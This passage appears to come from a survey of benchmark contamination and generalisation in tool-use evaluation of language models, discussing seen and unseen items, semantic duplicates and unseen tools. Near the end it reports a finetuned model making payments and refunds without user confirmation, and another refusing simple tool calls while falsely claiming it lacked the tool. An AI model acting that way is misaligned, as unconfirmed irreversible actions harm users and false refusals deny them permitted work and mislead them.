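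Even a correctly sorted unseen group can mislead if the leaked items were not typical. If mostly hard items leaked, the rest are easier, and their score overstates how well the model would have done on the whole test without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test items at known rates and use them to learn how to recognise memorised ones. One of their corrected scores is

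score = (1/n) · Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test items, mᵢ is the estimated probability that item i leaked, and cᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have solved it without the leak. The observed result yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score uses yᵢ for items that probably didn't leak and cᵢ for items that probably did.

They tested this on models from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which come in pairs, one trained with planted test items and one without. When the leaked items were hard, dropping them did not recover the clean score, and the correction had to include estimates of cᵢ. Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the leak estimates, but estimating cᵢ took far more data. A developer with complete records of the finetuning data knows which test items appear in it verbatim, but still has to estimate how the model would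 have done without them.

When training on planted items raises scores on other items, Wei and colleagues count the gain as generalisation, which needs no correction. This is questionable, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark can also raise scores on the other half, mostly without raising them on related benchmarks.

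## The view that unseen instances of the same benchmark are inflated too

A still stricter view holds that reporting seen and unseen scores separately is not enough. Training on some of a benchmark's items can raise the score on the others without making the model better at the skill being tested. If both scores rise together, the raw gap (seen minus unseen) stays small even though both are inflated.

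Suppose a base model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks, and after finetuning it solves 72% of the seen tasks and 70% of the unseen ones. The 2-point gap suggests little memorisation, but the 70% can still overstate the model's skill. If the model does no better than before on a different benchmark of the same skill, most of the 20 points it gained on unseen tasks probably come from something peculiar to the first benchmark. This is shallow generalisation, and Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most direct test of it so far.

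### Training on half of a benchmark

They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose training data are public. They split each of three benchmarks in half, finetuned the model on one half and scored it on both. They also scored it on a control benchmark from a similar field. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out the reasoning for each training item, and Olmo learned to imitate it.

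Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, each a long story with two suspects. They also used 1,000 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and 427 short Python tasks from MBPP. Some runs trained on exact copies of the items in the seen half, and others trained on semantic duplicates. To duplicate a mystery, they generated a new story from the logical outline of the old one. In the most altered version, they also replaced all the evidence about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped categories, such as shapes for colours. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote alternative solutions, which they checked with the benchmark's own tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

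| Benchmark (score before finetuning) | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR (66.0) | Most altered duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Reworded duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
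| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

MuSR fits the view closely. Training on exact copies raised the score by about 22 points on the seen half and 21 on the unseen half, while the control stayed flat. Comparing only the two halves would have suggested that training hardly inflated the score. Duplicates raised it as much as exact copies did.

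For an unseen mystery, copies of the other mysteries are ordinary training data, like a benchmark's training split, so the gain on the unseen half did not come from a leak. The model may have learned how MuSR mysteries are constructed, since every story follows a similar outline with evidence about means, motive and opportunity. It also learned from its teacher, the model that wrote the reasoning it trained on. In a shorter run on exact copies, Olmo reached 87.1% with reasoning written by Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself, and 82.5% with reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%. Some of the gain therefore depended on the quality of the reasoning and would not have come from exposure to the benchmark's questions alone.

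On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 points on the unseen half. Rewording the puzzles removed nearly all of the benefit, and combining rewording with shuffling and swapping categories lowered both halves to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that these puzzles differed too much from the originals. The results are hard to interpret because ZebraLogic puzzles had leaked into Olmo's RL data, so the model had already seen many of the "unseen" ones. Olmo's published ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute that rise to the leaked puzzles, but the same RL stage also trained the model on other problems.

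The MBPP results partly contradict the view. Exact copies produced ordinary memorisation, raising scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and by 2.4 on the unseen half, which is within the margin of error. The raw gap between the halves would have revealed this. Duplicates raised the two halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points, but they raised HumanEval, another set of Python problems, by 11.7, so their effect was not shallow. Perhaps practising with several correct solutions to a task taught the model more about programming than repeating a single one.

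### Weak controls

The control benchmarks matter as much as the halves, because a gain counts as shallow only if it doesn't appear elsewhere. Two of the three controls could easily have missed a real improvement. On TrueDetective, Olmo scored 28.3%, where guessing would give about 24%. If the stories are far too hard for the model, its reasoning could improve noticeably without it solving more of them. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so there is little reason to expect progress on logic puzzles to raise scores on it. HumanEval is the best match for its benchmark, and it is the only control on which the score rose. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their flat controls are weak evidence against transfer.

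Another possible explanation for the unchanged control score, that finetuning improved the model's reasoning but also did general damage that offset the gain, seems unlikely. After training on mysteries, Olmo's scores on six general benchmarks changed by at most 1.5 points.

### Similar texts that are not duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether any text on a similar topic would have helped. They converted the test items and Olmo's training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked the training texts closest to the test items, excluding duplicates. Finetuning on these texts hardly changed the MuSR score, which was 65.3% or 68.6% depending on which part of the finetuning data they came from. MBPP rose by an insignificant 2.4 points, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that similar topics do not explain the gains.

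That conclusion is sound, but the comparison doesn't show that duplicates are necessary. The texts closest to the mysteries had a similarity of at most about 0.4 out of 1, and a manual search found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. Most of the texts closest to ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles. A better comparison would use new mysteries from MuSR's own generator that duplicate no test item. The equal gains on the two halves suggest that these would raise scores about as much as duplicates do. If so, removing every duplicate from a training split would leave most of this inflation in place.

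### Contamination at a natural rate

Spiesberger and colleagues studied how often duplicates of test items get into training data by accident. They searched 260 GB of Olmo's training data, including all the finetuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, and used a language model to judge whether the texts closest to each test item were duplicates. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

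Their definition of a duplicate is so broad that anyone who has taken a programming course would count as having seen much of MBPP. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. A training example that asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list counts as a duplicate, because the same textbook algorithm solves both. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems shared an algorithm but were otherwise different.

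From the MBPP results they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then reproduced this rate with MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They finetuned the Olmo 3 base model on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. In a third run they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

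| Passes through the data | Half | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Seen | 56.3 | 58.1 | 71.1 |
| 5 | Unseen | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| 10 | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| 10 | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |

Before finetuning, the model solved about 50%, which is what guessing between two suspects would give. After ten passes, the model trained on semantic duplicates scored 11.4 points higher than the clean model on unseen mysteries. This is better evidence than a comparison with the base model, because both models had the same amount of finetuning. The size of the lead is less certain. There was no lead after five passes, and the clean model then got worse. Against the clean model's better score of 57.4%, the lead is only 5 points. Two Qwen models, including Qwen3-8B, also gained on unseen mysteries.

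In this experiment, training on exact copies raised scores on the seen half by 23 points over the clean run and had no effect on the unseen half. In the first experiment, exact copies had raised both halves equally, but that experiment started from a model that had already been finetuned and trained it only on mysteries. How far a gain spreads evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the benchmark.

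The rate is also natural only for individual items. All 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for an accident but not for deliberate training. In Yang and colleagues' ToolMind data, for example, tau-bench's training set supplied about 3.5% of the samples. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about training on a training split than about accidental leaks.

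### What would have to hold for tool use

All of these benchmarks test reasoning or programming. The result would carry over to tool use only if a tool-use benchmark's instances share something that a model can learn from some of them and use on the rest. Tau-bench's retail tasks clearly do, because they all have the same policy, tools and database. ToolBench has thousands of tools, so its instances have less in common. Still, ChatGPT wrote all of its training requests and also judges the results, and a model could learn which kinds of answer ChatGPT tends to accept.

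For unseen scores to be inflated, what the model learns would also have to be of little use elsewhere. A training split teaches rules that are useless outside the shop, such as allowing only one return or exchange per order, but it also teaches habits that would help at an airline, such as looking up an order before changing it. We can't tell from the unseen score how much of each the model learned.

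Results from tool use are mixed. Yang and colleagues' public training data helped on retail tasks but not on telecom, so what the model learned looks shallow, although telecom is a different kind of task. Xu and colleagues' model gained more points on two outside benchmarks than on BFCL. Neither group trained a model on half of a benchmark and compared it with a run without that data, so these results don't settle whether scores on unseen instances are inflated too.

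A tool-use version of the experiment would need a better control than TrueDetective. The control should test the same skill in a call format the model can already handle, and the base model should score well above chance on it. Otherwise a flat score may only mean the model has trouble with the new interface, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments with different harnesses. Good controls are hard to find. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) trained models on generated tool-use conversations and tested them on BFCL-v3, API-Bank and ACEBench, with BFCL-v4 as the held-out benchmark, chosen for its web search and memory tasks. A flat score on BFCL-v4 could mean that those tasks require other skills, while a rise could partly reflect conventions that BFCL-v4 shares with BFCL-v3.

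Duplicates are also hard to define in tool use. If two programming tasks are duplicates because the same algorithm solves both, then a request for a forecast in Nairobi nearly duplicates a request for one in Lisbon. With simple tools, almost every request that needs the same call would count as a duplicate. Researchers would have to limit the term to requests with the same arguments, or accept that a new request to a familiar tool is hardly ever unseen.

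The training method may matter too. Spiesberger and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged, and they caution that full finetuning may have different effects. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) found that LoRA consistently beat full finetuning on tool calling, and suggests that LoRA better preserves a model's existing skills. Spiesberger and colleagues also used only SFT, whereas in Kocyigit and Yildirim's contamination study, the effects that carried over to clean tests of the same skills came from RL.

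### Giving every model the same preparation

Cleaning the test set can't remove this inflation, because the unseen items may already be clean. The equal finetuning that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed doesn't depend on finding contaminated items. They compare preparing for a benchmark to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

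In the 2010s, researchers routinely finetuned language models for a benchmark on the same labelled data before comparing them. This practice faded after GPT-3, when a few examples in the prompt replaced finetuning. Developers now choose their own training data, and some prepare their models for a given test much more thoroughly than others.

An experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows that such preparation can raise scores without any memory of test items. They posed ARC and HellaSwag questions in two formats. In the first, the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest likelihood as a continuation of the question. In the second, the model saw all the options and had to pick one, as in MMLU. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag in the first format, but by 12.0 and 11.4 points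 in the second. The questions were the same, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more of the answers. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the first format cut their lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8.

Equal finetuning reduced the leads on multiple-choice ARC and HellaSwag to about 1 point. The finetuning data came from a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions that accompanies MMLU and draws on the training sets of other benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the data must resemble the task but need not closely resemble the test set. This helps in tool use, where many benchmarks have a tiny training split or none.

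To apply the remedy to tau2-bench, for example, researchers could collect tool-use conversations from other sources, convert them to tau2-bench's call format and remove any that duplicate a test task. They would then finetune each model on this collection and score it on the test split. All the models should get the same data, but not necessarily the same settings, since a learning rate that works well for one model may work poorly for another. In their ranking of 61 models, Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each model on each benchmark and used separate validation data to choose the best version.

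They considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. ToolBench would qualify easily, but AppWorld, with about 100 training tasks, and tau2-bench's telecom domain would not. Outside data are the only realistic option for these two. Some companies also don't readily let outsiders finetune their models, so a leaderboard of this kind would lack many of the models people most want to compare.

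Giving every model the same finetuning also corrects only the comparison between models, not their individual scores. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 50%, and after the same finetuning they score 74% and 73%. Model A's lead came almost entirely from better preparation. But 74% predicts model A's performance with unfamiliar tools no better than 70% did. If the shared data teach the benchmark's peculiarities, both models now benefit fully from knowing them, and their scores are more inflated than before. Measuring how well either model handles new tools still requires a second benchmark.

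### Later uses with agents

In 2026, several developers gave models the same finetuning before comparing them on agent benchmarks, mostly to measure the effect of earlier training rather than to correct a leaderboard. *MidTool* (2026) is the clearest case in tool use. It takes two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and gives a copy of each extra tool-use training. It then finetunes all four models on the same 100,000 examples from TOUCAN, a public collection, and scores them on BFCL-v3, tau2-bench and MCP-Universe. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) finetunes the two models it compares on the same set of about 430,000 recorded runs, which include software engineering, search and conversations with tools.

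Giving two models the same finetuning doesn't always close the gap between them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares an early version of its model, trained on reasoning but not on tool use, with a Qwen base model. After both received the same introductory agent training, the early version still did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use data to its pretraining narrowed the gap considerably. In a separate comparison, two models went through the same introductory training and then RL, and the one with tool-use data in its pretraining reached a higher level of performance.

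The introductory training may have been too short, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues require enough finetuning to make earlier preparation irrelevant. On the multiple-choice exam, three passes through about 100,000 examples were enough, but learning to work through a long task with tools may take much more. Or the earlier tool-use data may have given the model a real skill that brief finetuning cannot supply. In that case, a leaderboard ought to show the remaining gap.

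Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, object to finetuning as a remedy because it adds cost and changes the model under evaluation. They adapt the interface instead, giving a base model the first three steps of another model's run as plain text, rather than a chat, and letting it continue. On 100 software repair tasks, a Qwen3.5 model succeeded in 4.3% of attempts when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and in 33.0% with a looser mixture of headings and tags. A suitable prompt can therefore remove some of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar format without any training.

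They also followed one of their own models through pretraining. In the second stage, its share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but it still solved only 10% of the tasks. In the third stage, which introduced recorded agent runs and longer texts, it solved 27%. The model could already make valid calls, so familiarity with the call format explains little of that gain, though the longer texts may explain some of it. When they gave several models the same light finetuning, the models' ranking did not change.

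## The view that the tools, not only the instances, must be unseen

On this view, a fair test needs tools that are absent from the finetuning data, because the skill worth measuring is reading a new tool's description and using the tool correctly. This skill matters because tools change. A weather service may rename an argument or shut down, and a company may add its own tools that no model was trained on. When Qin and colleagues built ToolBench in 2023, they collected 10,853 tools from RapidAPI but discarded more than two thirds of them as unreliable.

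Testing a model with new requests for familiar tools doesn't show whether it can use unfamiliar ones, because it can call the familiar tools from memory. If the weather service replaces `city` in `get_forecast(city, date)` with a station number, the model may keep passing "Nairobi". A control benchmark also has new tools, but it usually changes the call format and the kind of task too. A drop in the score is easier to interpret if only the tools change.

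### ToolBench's three levels

Qin and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on ToolBench's training split and named the result ToolLLaMA. They tested it on new requests, which called for tools from the training data, new tools from categories in the training data (another weather service, say), or tools from entirely new categories. The table shows the percentage of requests completed by ToolLLaMA and by general models of the time that had no such finetuning. All the models received descriptions of the tools they needed and could abandon a failing series of calls to try another.

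| Request needs | What is new | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Text-Davinci-003 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Request only | 57.0 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 20.5 |
| One tool | Tool | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 44.0 | 31.0 |
| One tool | Category | 62.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 18.5 |
| Several tools from one category | Request only | 77.0 | 75.0 | 79.5 | 37.0 | 17.0 |
| Several tools from one category | Category | 77.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 42.0 | 20.5 |

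ToolLLaMA did at least as well with new tools as with trained ones, which Qin and colleagues present as robust generalisation. But on single-tool requests, ChatGPT and GPT-4 also scored higher with the new tools, so those requests were probably easier. Compared with ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA was 2.5 points ahead on trained tools, 4 behind on new tools and 1.5 ahead on new categories. The scores come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 requests per group, so differences of this size could be chance. The results show no consistent loss on new tools, but a loss of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

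They also lack a score for LLaMA-2 before finetuning. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* reports scores before and after finetuning for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on StableToolBench's version of the groups. On one-tool requests, the model's score rose from 49.1% to 66.3% where only the request was new, from 50.6% to 65.8% where the tool was new, and from 44.4% to 65.4% where the category was new. The gains were similar with and without new tools.

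That result is less reassuring than it looks because the model trained on only 2,300 of ToolBench's requests, so many tools in the "seen" group may never have appeared in its training. The labels of the other groups are also in doubt because ToolBench's released pool contains the test requests.

Qin and colleagues' test on a separate benchmark, APIBench, is better evidence that reading descriptions is a skill of its own. APIBench asks for calls that load machine-learning models from three online collections. ToolLLaMA had not trained on any of it, while another model, Gorilla, had. When the prompt included the description of the right function, ToolLLaMA wrote a correct call 88.8%, 85.9% and 88.6% of the time on the three collections. A Gorilla trained with descriptions in its prompts scored 89.3%, 93.0% and 94.2%, so training on the benchmark added at most about 7 points. A Gorilla that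 had practised calling these functions without reading their descriptions scored only 44.4%, 59.1% and 83.2% with the same prompts.

### New requests crossed with new tools

ToolBench's levels never pair a seen request with an unseen tool. In *GenTool*, He, Neville and colleagues (2025) built a test with all four combinations of seen and unseen requests and tools. They started from 800 requests, each with a tool that answers it fully, and had GPT-4o write weaker tools and further requests to suit those tools. For example, one request is for the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines. The strong tool returns both, and the weak tool returns only the restaurants.

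In every instance, the model can choose among several similar tools or answer without one. The table shows how He and colleagues built each combination and how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the correct tool after finetuning.

| Request | Correct tool | In training | In the test | Test items | Correct tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Unseen | The request, with no suitable tool or only the weak one | The same request, with a better tool that is absent from training | 2,996 | 92.8 |
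| Seen | Seen | The request with the weak tool; the strong tool with another request | The same request, with both tools on offer | 3,072 | 88.6 |
| Unseen | Unseen | Neither | A new request, with a strong tool that is absent from training | 448 | 80.6 |
| Unseen | Seen | The weak tool, with another request | A new request, with the weak tool or no suitable tool | 728 | 91.6 |

The correct tool for the "seen" requests changes between training and test, so they are not seen instances in the usual sense. A model that learned to answer the restaurant question with the weak tool will fail if it repeats that answer when the strong tool is available. High scores in the first two rows therefore can't come from repeating the training answer.

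Recall may even have lowered some scores. He and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on examples that contrast weak and strong tools. It picked the right tool 90.2% of the time for seen requests with unseen tools and 84.4% when both were unseen, but only 31.6% when both were seen. They don't break down the errors, but a model that kept choosing the weak tool it had learned would produce this pattern. Another copy, trained only on examples related to the test items, scored 17.1% overall, compared with 40.5% before any finetuning. Those examples presumably taught many of the outdated answers. He and colleagues conclude that models memorise tools rather than understand them. It is safer to conclude only that memorised answers do harm when the correct answer has changed.

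Accuracy on new requests was 11 points lower when the tools were also unseen, which is the comparison that matters for the view that tools must be unseen. This gap has little effect on the overall score of 90.2% because new requests with unseen tools make up only 6% of the test. It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the tools being new, because the group with seen tools includes requests that no tool fits, which may be easier or harder, and He and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score for each group.

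### New applications and new domains

According to *ToolCompass*, the applications held out for AppWorld's challenge test are Amazon and Gmail, and every task in that test requires at least one of them. The model looks up the functions of these simulated applications while it works. Many challenge tasks also use familiar applications. For example, one task requires replacing an attachment in a Gmail draft with a file from the user's file system. Amazon and Gmail are unseen only in finetuning, since the base model has probably read about the real services.

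*ToolCompass* adds a second split of this kind, on the FTRL benchmark, which has questions for 4,545 lookup tools. It holds out five subject domains, including sports and zoology, but the training tools still cover the same kinds of function, such as searching, comparing and calculating. A model may therefore have had plenty of practice at searching without ever having used a zoology tool.

The ToolCompass method is meant to exploit this overlap. Searching for products on Amazon is similar to searching for songs on Spotify, but the researchers found that ordinary RL grouped a model's internal representations of calls mostly by application. ToolCompass adds a training objective that draws together the representations of calls with the same function. The table compares it with ordinary RL, with MatchTIR (an RL method that rewards calls for matching a reference solution), and with four models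 not finetuned for these tests. AppWorld scores are percentages of tasks completed. FTRL scores combine the share of sub-questions solved with how few calls the model needed.

| Model | AppWorld, familiar applications | AppWorld, new applications | FTRL, familiar domains | FTRL, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, not finetuned | 70.2 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, not finetuned | 70.8 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
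| GLM-5.2, not finetuned | 58.3 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, not finetuned | 70.2 | 55.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary RL | 58.3 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 39.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary RL | 70.8 | 61.2 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MatchTIR | 75.6 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |

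The MatchTIR results are the best argument for this view. MatchTIR beat ordinary RL on familiar applications, by 11 points with the smaller model and 5 with the larger one, but did about 3 points worse on new applications with both models. A developer who tested only on familiar applications would have chosen the method that did worse on new ones. ToolCompass improved on ordinary RL in both settings, by 8 or 9 points on new applications.

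The FTRL results deserve less weight because only 32 test questions need a tool from a new domain, and because the researchers, following an earlier protocol, used the test split to choose their training settings. They also tried a stricter split that excluded calculating, analysing and identifying functions from training. On questions that needed one of these functions, ToolCompass scored 60.4 and ordinary RL scored 56.7.

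*ToolCompass* has no scores for the Qwen models before finetuning, so the total effect of training is unknown. One comparison suggests that AppWorld's own training tasks were not essential. With ordinary RL, the smaller Qwen model completed 57.2% of all AppWorld test tasks after training on AppWorld and 53.0% after training on FTRL, which has entirely different tools.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

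A tool can be absent from the finetuning data and still closely resemble one that is there. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* measures this resemblance for the tools in ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions. It converts each tool's documentation into an embedding, compares it with those of the training tools, and sorts the ToolHop tools into groups of low, medium and high similarity.

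Three examples show what the scores mean. A tool that extracts the first letter of a text scored 0.56 against a service that returns random words with a given beginning. Both handle letters but do different jobs. A tool for finding family relationships scored 0.76 against a service about historical figures, which could sometimes supply the same information. Two tools that both deal with people's occupations and titles scored 0.86.

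The researchers compared two versions of a model on 330 questions that each required tools from all three groups. The version trained only on recorded solutions called the high-similarity tools more often than the others. The other version, ToolMaster, had learned to test unfamiliar tools on sample inputs before answering the question, and it called tools from the three groups about equally often. Its advantage was also larger on questions that needed a low-similarity tool than on those that needed only high-similarity ones. A score on "unseen tools" can therefore depend heavily on how many near copies of training tools the test contains.

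Training on similar tools doesn't always help, though. He and colleagues counted how many training tools resembled each test tool. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of related examples for tools already in the training data, but for unseen tools it fell at first and rose only when there were many. Perhaps the model picks up a habit from a few similar tools but needs more of them to learn when the habit applies.

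Testing on outside benchmarks can also reveal losses that don't show up with familiar tools. Another RL method, trained on the same ToolBench requests as ToolMaster, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on StableToolBench from 43.4% to 58.4% but lowered its score on TMDB, a set of requests about films, from 69% to 56%. ToolMaster raised the StableToolBench average to 66.4% and the TMDB score to 86%. The TMDB scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 requests, so the size of the 13-point loss is uncertain, but the loss is unlikely to be pure chance.

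### From an office to a shop

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested models on both new tools and new kinds of task. Their benchmark, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, meetings, email and to-do lists. Each tool has a label for its effect, such as reading data or making an irreversible change. A program replays the model's calls and checks that they reached the goal and changed nothing else, and that the user confirmed every irreversible step.

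They trained Qwen3-4B with supervised finetuning on about 21,000 examples, 5,976 of them from the simulated office and the rest from public tool-use collections. One test set has new requests for the nine kinds of task used in training. A "hard" set adds six irrelevant tools and eight new kinds of task. The last set uses an online shop whose 17 tools share no name, argument or type of record with the office tools. The table gives each gain in points and as a share of the room left for improvement, (after − before) / (100 − before).

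| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained kinds of task | 52.6 | 99.2 | 46.6 | 98% |
| Hard set, all tasks | 51.7 | 81.5 | 29.8 | 62% |
| Hard set, trained kinds only | 46.3 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99% |
| Hard set, new kinds only | 57.3 | 59.7 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Online shop | 74.4 | 82.6 | 8.2 | 32% |

In points, or additional requests completed per hundred, the gain in the shop is less than a fifth of the gain on trained tasks. As a share of the room left for improvement, it is about a third. The two measures differ because the untrained model already solved 74.4% of the shop tasks, so it could gain at most 25.6 points.

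Kovalenko and Redchych's results for three other small models show why both measures are useful. Those models started at between 8% and 14% in the shop and gained 26, 27 and 41 points, which looks like much better transfer than Qwen3-4B's 8-point gain. As shares of the room left for improvement, their gains were 30%, 30% and 47%, much closer to Qwen3-4B's 32%. The share can also mislead, because a strong model's remaining failures are probably its hardest cases.

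Nearly all of the hard set's overall rise from 52% to 81% comes from the nine kinds of task the model was trained on, though Kovalenko and Redchych describe it as a result on unseen kinds. On the eight new kinds, gains and losses almost cancelled out. Success rose from 32% to 100% when the user said there was no need to ask before cancelling a meeting, but fell from 75% to 19% when the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, because the model was now more inclined to act anyway.

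So the model gained less on new kinds of task with familiar tools than on a new domain with unfamiliar tools. That may not be typical, because Kovalenko and Redchych designed these tasks to expose particular weaknesses. But it means that testing with unseen tools is not automatically harder or more informative.

The model also became more dangerous in the shop, despite its higher score there. Before finetuning, it made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without the user's confirmation in 547 tasks. Afterwards it made 24, and its success rate at buying an item fell from 75% to 32%. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that it had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools.

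An earlier version of the training data caused a failure that none of these test sets revealed. The model trained on it solved 99.4% of the trained kinds of task and 79.0% of the shop tasks. On BFCL's "non-live" tests, which are single-turn requests written by the benchmark's developers, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It answered 374 of 400 simple Python requests without calling a tool, whereas the untrained model called one every time. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just been given.

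The cause was a set of stock refusals in the public training data. Kovalenko and Redchych removed the 1,751 conversations that contained them and limited the number of other examples that began without a tool call. Training on the cleaned data brought the BFCL score back to 84.8%, although the model then called tools too readily when none fitted the request. The problem had not shown up in the shop score, even though the shop's tools were new to the model, probably because the shop tasks resembled the office tasks in other ways. A test with unseen tools in a familiar environment therefore can't replace an outside benchmark.

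### Whether unseen tools are simply harder

The obvious objection to this view is that a model may score lower on unseen tools because those tools, or the tasks that need them, are harder. In AppWorld, difficulty may explain the whole drop for some models. The four models without finetuning scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new applications. The models trained with ordinary RL or ToolCompass scored 2 to 10 points lower, so there is no sign that they depended on the training applications. The drops for MatchTIR, 15 and 17 points, were larger than those of all four models without finetuning, and difficulty alone doesn't easily explain them.

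Unseen tools can also be easier. All four models scored 3 to 21 points higher on FTRL's new domains than on its familiar ones. In EffectWorld, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 21.8 points higher on the shop tasks than on the office tasks. In both cases, a finetuned model that had learned little about new tools would seem to have learned more.

The usual answer is to score the base model on the same tests and subtract the difference it already shows. The finetuned Qwen3-4B scored 16.6 points lower in the shop than on the trained office tasks, while the base model had scored 21.8 points higher in the shop, so the adjusted gap is 38.4 points. The final scores alone therefore understate how much of the improvement was tied to the office. The adjusted gap is somewhat exaggerated because the base model had less room to improve in the shop, but finetuning still achieved 98% of the possible improvement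 in the office and only 32% in the shop.

Other companies' models are a worse comparison than the base model, because their training may have covered similar tools. *ToolCompass* suggests this is why some of them did well on AppWorld's familiar applications. A stronger design, which none of these experiments used, would train two copies of the base model on different halves of the tools and test both copies on all of them. Each tool would then be seen for one copy and unseen for the other, so differences in difficulty between tools would largely cancel out.

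## What a gap between seen and unseen scores shows

A finetuned model may score higher on seen items than on unseen ones because it memorized the seen items, because those items were easier to begin with, or by chance. The base model's gap between the two sets gives some indication of the difference in difficulty. A better reference is the gap from a control run, in which the same base model is finetuned with the same budget on data that excludes the seen items.

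### Three quantities from four scores

Let S and U be the finetuned model's scores on the seen and unseen items, and S₀ and U₀ the control run's scores on the same two groups. Then

raw gap = S − U

adjusted gap = (S − U) − (S₀ − U₀)

shared gain = U − U₀

The adjusted gap and the shared gain add up to S − S₀, the total improvement on the seen items. The adjusted gap is the part that depends on having trained on those particular items, while the shared gain is the part that also appears on items the model never saw.

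Spiesberger and colleagues report all four scores in their experiment with a natural rate of contamination. The table shows the percentage of MuSR murder mysteries that Qwen3-8B solved before finetuning and after ten passes through each of three training sets.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.4 | 51.2 | 4.2 |
| No copies of mysteries (control run) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
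| Exact copies of the seen half | 99.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 |
| Semantic duplicates of the seen half | 73.6 | 68.9 | 4.7 |

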